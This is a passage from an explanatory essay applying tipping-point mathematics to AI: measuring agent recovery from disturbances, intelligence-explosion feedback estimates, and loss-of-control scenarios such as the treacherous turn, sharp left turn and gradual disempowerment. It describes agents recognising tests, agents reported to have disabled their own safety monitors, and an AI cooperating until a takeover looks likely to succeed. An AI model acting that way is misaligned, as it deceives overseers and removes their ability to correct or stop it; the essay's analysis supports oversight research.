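Something would also have to slowly weaken the agent's stability, as damage weakens the drone's. Task length is a plausible candidate, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. OpenAI also recommends that tests match the length of real tasks. The example of the hovering drone supports this advice, because a short or easy test might miss a weakness that appears only in demanding work.

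Even if recovery slows, there may be no sharp threshold ahead. *World Model Science* (2026) describes 22 experiments on language-model agents doing long tasks. Under greater stress, errors that had stayed contained persisted and spread to later work that depended on them. But the evidence did not support a sharply defined critical regime, and simple persistence explained part of the pattern.

Autocorrelation alone can be hard to interpret in such systems, because any quantity that changes little from one round to the next will have a high autocorrelation, whether or not a tipping point is near. For example, *Human Values Matter* (2026) compared simulated communities of agents with different values and found an autocorrelation of 0.985 under one condition and 0.958 under another. The paper treats the higher figure as a sign of slower recovery and a nearer tipping point.

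A deliberate disturbance would measure recovery more directly. It should be small and harmless, such as a failed software tool, an ambiguous request or a message suggesting work outside the assignment. A large disturbance could cause the change it was meant to predict, as a single accepted cheat often did in Vaid's experiments.

*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) argues that a warning depends on what the observer measures and which disturbance the observer has in mind. An agent that recovers well from a failed tool may still recover badly from a suggestion to ignore a safety rule, so supervisors would need to test recovery from each separately.

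Recovery could mean that the agent returns to its assigned task, respects its limits and keeps doing both without another reminder. An apology would not count if the agent then carried on as before. The supervisors should fix this definition before the test, or they might adjust it to fit the results.

AI developers have an advantage over drone engineers because they can copy an agent in the middle of a task. They could save its context and working files after one hour and again after eight, run many copies from each point, and disturb half of them, using the rest as a baseline. Suppose the disturbed copies departed from instructions more often than the baseline, and this excess halved every 5 actions in copies saved after one hour but every 20 actions in copies saved after eight. Recovery would then have become four times slower.

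If the effect were as small as the difference at 10% damage, developers would need about 120 independent tasks at each stage for an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard one-sided test. If it were as large as the difference at 15% damage, they would need about 13. Running more copies of a single task would not fully replace testing different tasks, because the copies share the same history.

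### An agent that reacts to the test

Unlike a rotor, an AI agent might behave differently because it is being measured. If it recognises a planted message as a test, it may return to its instructions sooner than it otherwise would, and the supervisors would overestimate its stability. It might also interfere with the measurement. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had disabled or weakened their own safety monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

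Supervisors could reduce the problem by keeping the records where the agent cannot change them and by studying natural disturbances, such as real software failures, as well as planted ones. If the agent recovered much faster from planted disturbances than from similar natural ones, it might be recognising the tests. Supervisors should also treat gaps in the monitoring record as a warning, because otherwise the worst sessions could drop out of the data, as the crashed flights did in the drone study.

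Even accurate measurements would give no warning of some failures. Van Beers and colleagues do not expect critical slowing down before an instantaneous failure, such as a catastrophic fault. Similarly, an agent that follows its instructions until it finds an opportunity to break them might recover normally from every small disturbance before then.

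## AI research that speeds itself up

AI companies now use their own models for much of the research that produces the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

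Better AI may speed up the research that improves AI further. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

### A model of the feedback

Let S be the quality of AI software. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. A simple model of the feedback is

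dS/dt = c·S^(1+a−b)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a is the return to research effort. Better software acts like a larger or faster research staff, and each doubling of S multiplies research output by 2^a. The exponent b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S multiplies the research output needed for the next 1% improvement by 2^b. If a and b are equal, the two effects cancel and S grows by a constant percentage each year. The growth rate rises if the ratio r = a/b is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

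Software quality has no natural unit, so setting b = 1 simply chooses one, and a is then the same as r. The table gives the length of successive doublings of S, counting the first as 1:

| Doubling | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Third | 1.32 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Sixth | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eleventh | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

At a = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit within about 7.7 times the length of the first. If the first took six months, S would become infinite in just under four years. Since nothing real can become infinite, some limit missing from the equation would have to slow growth before then. At a = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. S still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

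### A threshold without a second stable state

The value r = 1 is a threshold because the long-run outcome is completely different on either side of it. It is not a tipping point in the strict sense, because nothing jumps when r crosses it. When r is 0.99, each doubling takes 0.7% longer than the last, and when r is 1.01, each takes 0.7% less time. Growth looks smooth on both sides, so an observer would not notice the crossing.

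There is no hysteresis either. If ideas became harder to find, progress would begin to slow when r fell back below 1, the same threshold at which it had begun to speed up, although the company would keep the software it already had.

Software quality also fails the first condition for a usable warning, because it only grows. Its growth rate can have a resting value, though. Suppose that the supply of people and chips increases steadily, so that c grows at a rate n. With b = 1, the growth rate of S, written u, follows

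du/dt = u[n − (1 − a)u]

If a is below 1, the growth rate u settles at n/(1 − a), and after a small disturbance it returns there at a recovery rate of n. This recovery rate does not depend on a, so an observer would see no critical slowing down as a approached 1. The resting growth rate would instead rise without limit.

### The multiplier

This rise in the growth rate is the one close parallel with the climate. If each gain in AI produces a further gain g times as large, the total gain is 1/(1 − g) times the first, as with the loop gain of a lake. That multiple is 2 at g = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. In the growth model, a has the same role as g, because feedback multiplies the growth rate n by 1/(1 − a).

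A similar amplification occurs near a fold. In the fold equation, a small change in the control parameter moves the stable state by 1/k times as much, where k is the recovery rate, which approaches zero near the fold. A lake near its threshold therefore reacts more strongly to each extra load of fertiliser. A laboratory near r = 1 would make more progress with each extra chip or human insight.

A developer could in principle watch for this growing response instead of slower recovery, but small errors in g matter most when g is high. An estimate of 0.5 that is accurate to within 0.05 puts the multiplier between 1.8 and 2.2, while an equally accurate estimate of 0.9 puts it between 6.7 and 20.

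### Looking for g inside a laboratory

To measure g, a laboratory would have to find out how much a given improvement in AI speeds up research, and how much that extra speed then improves AI. Most published figures cover only AI's share of the research work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time rather than useful work, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also warns that the tasks AI does worst will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and that a shortage of computing power may become one too.

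In November, OpenAI published success rates for coding agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

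OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If output is proportional to staff, a team that lost 40% of its staff would break even if the agents multiplied each remaining person's output by about 1.7. But people are poor judges of such trade-offs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a similar staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

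The models' pace of improvement is better evidence. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

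These figures allow a crude estimate of g. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's extra help would be 1.2 times the original. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 1.67 (2 / 1.2), which corresponds to g = 0.4. The same calculation gives a g of about 0.2 if the pace has risen 1.3-fold and about 0.5 if it has tripled.

All three values are well below 1, but they may be too low. AI was already helping before October 2025, and some of the help it gives now will improve only later models. The calculation also averages over all the help AI gives, but an explosion depends on how much the next improvement adds. The next improvement could add more than the average if it lets AI take over a task that was holding up everything else.

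Other evidence suggests that the acceleration itself may be smaller. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Todd had earlier suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong Anthropic model might be a fluke, or that the company might have caught up after lagging on this index.

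Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. People who have the data can also disagree about what it shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

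A controlled experiment would be more informative. A company could give a new model to half its research teams, keep the other half on the old one for several months, and compare the improvements each half produced. The extra improvement, divided by the difference in quality between the two models, would be an estimate of g.

The teams would have to avoid sharing results, which is difficult within one company, and the company would have to accept slower progress in half of its teams. Resources might also move between projects during the experiment. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power allocated to one kind of training for those models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The result would also apply to only one generation of models, and g may change with each generation.

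The experiment also needs a common measure of improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. One candidate measure is the loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss and proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on their models. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

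In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so it could miss much of the improvement in AI's ability to do research. Kaplan also argues that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to align it with human intentions.

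### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, who used the history of AI research to estimate r for three subfields. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

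Such estimates describe a fully automated laboratory. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before that, when AI can do only some research tasks. During this period, both efficiency and capability have to improve. Efficiency is the amount of research AI can do per unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all.

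If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how well one task can substitute for another, automating half of the tasks raises output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% raises that limit to about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

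Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so better data on it would narrow the forecast more than anything else.

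An r above 1 need not mean a fast takeoff, because the speed also depends on how far above 1 it is. At r = 1.07, each doubling in the simple model takes 0.95 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes 21 times as long as the first doubling. If the first doubling took six months, the acceleration would take more than ten years.

### Whether computing power limits the feedback

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and software progress alone does not supply more chips. If a 10% increase in research labour alone has about the same effect as a 7% increase in both labour and chips, then a is only 0.7 times as large when the number of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would then become 0.84 to 1.33, which lies on both sides of the threshold.

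The evidence is mixed on how much computing power limits AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a larger AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, computing power may remain a bottleneck even after AI has taken over the research labour.

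The disagreement is therefore largely about how large experiments must be to be useful. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this. Tadepalli's 49% does not resolve the disagreement, because that model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments.

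A laboratory can also get more out of its chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill, which it calls experimental research taste, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The study also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared models with the best human attempt at each. If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that the best expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2.

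The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every three months since. If this skill carries over to full-sized research, it would have the same effect as faster chips, and it is improving far more quickly than chips are.

Measured by the quality of a model's best solution, regardless of the time it took, progress doubled every 14.6 months throughout and did not accelerate. Models were reaching the experts' results much sooner, but their own final results were improving at the same rate as before. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to be easy to check and to give quick feedback. An idea whose benefit appears only in a three-month training run would be a much harder test of research taste.

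### The case for a rapid takeoff

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think an intelligence explosion is plausible enough to need urgent preparation. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ now. If AI research could use even a small part of that increase, progress would be much faster.

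They accept that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but think newer models are probably approaching that point. They also cite work by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and coauthors, which found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

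This sort of evidence strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the probability that improving research taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that their eight problems represent research at the largest companies.

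### The case for bottlenecks and slow change

Others expect bottlenecks, such as the length of training runs, to slow the process. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not automatically shorten it. In the simple model with a = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months, the sixth doubling takes three months. Further acceleration would then require shorter runs or improvements to models that have already been trained, which Chan and colleagues consider possible but unproven.

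Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, and Tamay Besiroglu argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that computing power is the bottleneck. They said that better algorithms have depended on ever more computing power for experiments, so a vast AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips would achieve much less than its size suggests. If they are right, estimates of r from past research may be too high for a laboratory that cannot add chips, because the supply of chips was growing quickly when that research was done.

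Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the rest of the world only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it. This is compatible with a high r inside a laboratory. A company's models could improve tenfold in a year while hospitals and courts took a decade to change how they work. But slow adoption elsewhere would not protect people from a model that caused harm from inside the laboratory.

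They also warn that high benchmark scores often fail to translate into usefulness in real work, which is harder to test. This bears directly on r, because METR's estimate and TasteVal both rely on well-specified tasks with results that are easy to check. If AI research as a whole depends on open-ended judgement, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, both measurements may overestimate the feedback.

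The acceleration seen so far fits both a process that keeps accelerating and one that levels off. In the simple model with r above 1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before S would become infinite, so the pace has only doubled when half of that time has passed. With g at 0.5, the pace also doubles but then stays constant, so the two cases diverge only after the first doubling. If that doubling took a year, an accelerating process would double its pace again in six months and once more in the next three. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up on Anthropic's index is almost wide enough for one of those doublings to go undetected.

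## Loss of human control over AI

If AI systems speed up AI research, people will have less time to notice that they are losing the power to correct or stop those systems. Some writers expect this loss of control to come suddenly, when an AI system that has always behaved well takes over. Others expect people to gradually give up many small kinds of influence until they cannot get them back.

### The treacherous turn

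*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an imagined future in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it grows more capable, so the team releases it. Once the AI is strong enough, it turns against them "without warning or provocation", which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

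The AI cooperates at first because its goals conflict with its developers' goals and it is too weak to pursue them openly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that people would modify the AI or shut it down if it revealed its goals early. Bostrom describes two less obvious cases. In the first, an AI malfunctions on purpose in a way that reassures the engineers who study the failure, so that they trust a successor with similar goals. In the second, the AI has nothing to hide at first. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it might do excellent work until it is clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

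In a tipping-point model, the state variable is the AI's behaviour, and the control parameter is its chance of succeeding if it tries to take over. Loss of human control is plausibly a second stable state, because an AI that had seized enough resources could use them to stop people from regaining control. But this feedback begins only after the AI switches from cooperating to taking over, so it does not weaken the AI's cooperation beforehand.

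Suppose the AI values continued cooperation at 20, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It then cooperates as long as its chance of success is below 20%. A small disturbance, such as a failed software tool, does not change this comparison, so the AI can return to its task as quickly when its chance is 19% as when it is 1%. Recovery tests would show no slowing before the AI switches from cooperation to attempting a takeover. In Bostrom's story, the AI's record even improves as the switch approaches, and a trustworthy AI could produce the same record.

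Developers might still get a warning by tracking the control parameter, which means testing whether an AI has the abilities a takeover would require. An AI might also overestimate its chances and make a failed attempt that serves as a warning, though a more capable AI would be less likely to make that mistake.

There is little experimental evidence on whether a treacherous turn would arise by itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce one in simple simulated environments, with rewards that favoured deceiving an observer. No agent learned this behaviour through ordinary training, but the team could easily plant similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or giving agents examples to imitate. A network can therefore behave this way, but results from such simple environments are weak evidence of what an advanced model would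 learn.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI researcher Soares describes a sudden loss of control that does not have to begin with deception. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Soares expects that these lessons will at some point let the AI master fields far beyond its training, such as bioengineering, but that the good behaviour it learned in training, such as letting people shut it down, will not carry over. Soares calls this the sharp left turn.

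Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and humans evolved a liking for food and sex as a result. When humans became intelligent enough to understand evolution, they kept these likings rather than adopting the goal of leaving more descendants, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

Soares uses the language of dynamical systems, saying that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", a state that systems slide into, and that alignment with human wishes has no similar well. Capability would then be the state variable, and the amount of training would be the control parameter. However, Soares does not say whether an AI is in a stable state before the turn. Without one, it would have no recovery from small disturbances that could slow down and so warn of the turn. Alignment could not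 provide this warning either, because on this account nothing restores it after a disturbance.

Soares expects AI systems to do better on alignment tests before the turn, which would create a false sense of security. This makes the theory hard to test in advance, and Soares admits that sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as could AI passing certain capability thresholds without a turn.

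Some reply that AI progress will be more continuous. Before a small team builds an AI that could threaten the world, a government or other large organisation would have a slightly weaker one and could use it to prevent a takeover. Soares answers that humans quickly outperformed other animals on measures such as flying speed and cargo capacity. Some critics respond that natural selection is a poor guide to deliberate engineering. Others argue that humans owe their advantage to inventing culture, so an AI developed within that culture could not repeat the leap.

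*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them. If that is right, autonomy may be a better control parameter than training, and developers could increase autonomy in small steps. But a system that behaves well at one step could still behave differently at the next.

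### Perrier's fold model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, explicitly modelled an AI catastrophe as a fold. The state x is a measurable property of an AI system, such as its degree of misalignment. The control parameter α, which varies at random, might be computing power, autonomy or the strength of attacks on the system. x stays near zero and causes no loss until α crosses a threshold, when x jumps to a large value and causes a loss Y that grows with x.

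According to Perrier's main claim, the probability that the loss Y exceeds a large amount y equals the probability that α exceeds its threshold by an offset η(y), which shrinks to zero as y grows. If so, an extreme catastrophe would be almost as likely as crossing the threshold, and limiting either probability would limit the other.

The model represents the AI system as a ball rolling on a surface of height

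V = x³ − αx

The ball can rest only where the slope, 3x² − α, is zero. When α is positive, there are two such points, a valley at x = √(α/3) and a hilltop at x = −√(α/3). When α is negative, the surface slopes the same way everywhere, so the ball never comes to rest. A stable state therefore exists only above the threshold α = 0, but Perrier's argument requires a safe stable state below it.

Reversing the sign of α would put the stable state on the correct side, but the system would then have no second state to jump to. Adding an x⁴ term would create one, as adding a cubic term does for the fold equation.

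The size of the jump is also wrong. Just above the threshold, the stable value of x is close to zero: 0.1 when α is 0.03 and 0.01 when α is 0.0003. The proof instead assumes that x grows without limit as α falls towards the threshold.

If the loss is x², it equals α/3 in the valley, so a loss of y requires α to be 3y above the threshold. This offset grows with the loss, as it also does in a later formula in Perrier's proof. That contradicts the main claim, which requires the offset to shrink to zero.

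If the offset did shrink to zero, a 2% chance of crossing the threshold would mean a close to 2% chance of a loss larger than any given amount. If the offset grows, extreme losses require α to be far above the threshold. With a loss of x², extreme losses are then unusually common only if extreme values of α are also unusually common, and the fold does not make those values more common.

One part of the argument still holds, which is that a catastrophe that requires crossing the threshold can be no more probable than the crossing itself. This limit holds for any shape of the surface, but it follows directly from Perrier's assumption that the loss is zero below the threshold. If random shocks could cause a loss below the threshold, through noise-induced tipping, even this limit would fail.

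A corrected fold would also support a modest version of the main claim. In the earlier cubic example, the system jumps a distance of about 1.73 even if it barely crosses the threshold. If the loss equals the distance moved, the probability of a loss greater than 1 is the same as the probability of crossing. The probability of much larger losses still depends on how far α goes.

Perrier's model gives no early warning. It treats α as a single random draw and does not describe how the system changes over time, so it has no recovery rate to measure. Perrier also does not specify what α represents in a real AI system, and without that nobody can estimate the probability of crossing the threshold.

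### Gradual loss of control

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts sudden takeovers, which it calls "decisive" risks, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions make society less resilient until some further event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total can cause irreversible change.

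In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks of household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage.

This picture gives a fairly good reason to expect critical slowing down, because losing resilience means losing the ability to recover. If it is correct, institutions should take longer to return to normal after each shock, such as a cyberattack on a payment system. The final trigger would be much harder to predict, because the tipping could be noise-induced. Kasirzadeh discusses critical thresholds and the mathematics of sudden transitions but leaves their detailed application to AI for other work, without specifying which quantity to measure or where its threshold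 might be.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that requires no triggering event and no AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to replace people, who will then have less influence over these institutions. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

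In a tipping-point model of losing control over AI, the state variable is human influence and the control parameter is how well AI competes with human labour. Feedback runs between institutions such as companies and legislatures. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby for laws that allow more replacement, which increases their profits and political power. In the second stable state, where human influence is low, people could no longer use votes, strikes or purchases to restore it.

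Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice the change and use one institution to correct another, they may only move the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A country that refuses to automate may also fall behind countries that automate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a substantial assumption, because serious economic or political disruption could also interrupt the building of chips and data centres.

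Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open research question. Without one, human influence might decline smoothly as AI improves, and the loss might be permanent only because AI never gets worse. In that case, there would be no hysteresis and no particular reason for recovery from disturbances to slow down, and the best warning would be the downward trend.

Proposed measures of a decline in human influence include the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation and AI's share of national income. The best existing record is labour's share of the US economy, which has stayed at about 60% for over a century. It shows no loss of human influence so far, but a century of annual figures is too short to compare autocorrelation reliably.

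### A fold in dependence on AI

People who can no longer do a job without AI will have trouble checking its work or switching it off. Researchers have recently built models of this dependence that have a true fold. In one, *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), each person works either alone or with AI and tends to copy others who are doing better. A person's skill rises towards 1 when they work alone and falls towards 0 when they rely on AI.

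Work done alone is worth the person's skill. Work done with AI is worth b − 0.25x, where b is AI's basic benefit and x is the share of people using it. The second term reflects the lower value of work that resembles everyone else's. In the simplest version, average skill settles at 1 − x, so AI's advantage over unaided work is

(b − 0.25x) − (1 − x) = b − 1 + 0.75x

With b = 0.6, this is −0.4 when nobody uses AI and +0.35 when everybody does. Both situations therefore sustain themselves, although the technology is the same.

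Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studied a similar model without the penalty for similar work. Both models show hysteresis when AI's benefit slowly rises and then falls:

| Model | Adoption jumps at | Adoption falls back at |
|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues, average skill only | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| Frigerio and colleagues, individual skills that adapt quickly | 0.96 | 0.79 |
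| Lambiotte, 2% of decisions made at random | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The gap narrows when the model tracks individual skills, because people who work alone stay more skilled than the average and are worth copying.

Growing dependence should show critical slowing down in these models. If a few people in a population of experts start using AI, their share shrinks at a rate of 0.8(1 − b) in Lambiotte's model without random decisions, where one unit of time is the average interval between a person's decisions about using AI. If people reconsider once a week, the share halves in less than two weeks at b = 0.5 but takes almost nine weeks at b = 0.9.

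An observer who measures only AI use and average skill could still miss the warning. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some populations returned to independent work and others became fully dependent on AI, depending on which people held the skill. Across a wider range of starting skills, average skill predicted the outcome in 86% of runs. A fuller set of measures, including the spread of skill among people working alone, predicted it in 97%. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 71%.

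Rapid improvement in AI would also shorten the warning time. If b rises from 0.1 to 1.2 in about two years, AI users become a majority only when b reaches 1.11. If people make decisions weekly, this happens about 29 weeks after b passes the threshold of 0.82. Ice sheets show a similar but longer delay. A temporary rise in b can also cause lasting dependence. When Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2 for about 16 weeks, as a period of very low prices might, the population stayed dependent after b returned to 0.6.

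Other models produce thresholds in different ways. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), how much a single user has already learned determines how much access to a tool they can have before losing the underlying skill. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes a transcritical bifurcation, where two states meet and exchange stability. Recovery also slows near this kind of bifurcation, but hysteresis need not follow. The agreement between these models is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers built the loss of skill into each one.

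### Evidence that dependence is hard to reverse

Several studies have found that people perform worse without AI or automation after relying on it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, collect some of the results:

- Students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had not used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the difference.
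- After 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors detected growths called adenomas at a rate 21% lower when they worked without the AI.
- After long use of autopilots, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness.

These results suggest that skills can weaken but don't show that the loss lasts. Frigerio and colleagues say existing experiments leave this open, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that early studies do not establish a persistent decline once assistance ends. No one appears to have measured a dependence on AI that remained after people stopped using it and practised again, and no one has measured hysteresis in a whole profession or institution. OpenAI's survey of its researchers measured how much they value coding agents, not whether they could still work without them.

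Park and colleagues predict that human skill will collapse once AI reaches about 85% of human ability. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills fade but not the existence of a threshold or a second stable state. They fitted their model to school mathematics results from 15 countries, but took the growth of internet use directly from data. This left out the feedback from falling skill to greater reliance, so the good fit cannot confirm the threshold.

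Their claim that recovery would take centuries does not follow from their equation either. They estimate the recovery time as 100/α, where α is the rate of learning. But under their equation, if everyone stopped using AI, skill would rise from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, more than 20 times faster. Dependence lasts in this model mainly because people keep delegating, and much less because they cannot relearn.

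The most important missing measurement is how quickly people relearn skills they lost while relying on AI. In the version of Lambiotte's model without random decisions, this speed determines the level to which AI's benefit must fall before people return to independent work. Doubling it raises that level from 0.32 to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting has no effect. The studies of students, doctors and pilots measured how much skill people had lost, but not how quickly they regained it. To measure relearning, researchers would have to take AI away from experienced users for several months and test their unaided skill every few weeks.

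## Acting before a threshold whose position is unknown

People often have to act without knowing how far away a threshold is. Economists have studied how groups behave in that situation and how much caution is worthwhile. Their work doesn't depend on critical slowing down, so it may apply to AI even where the warning signals don't.

### Ten players and a shared loss

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Germany to play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

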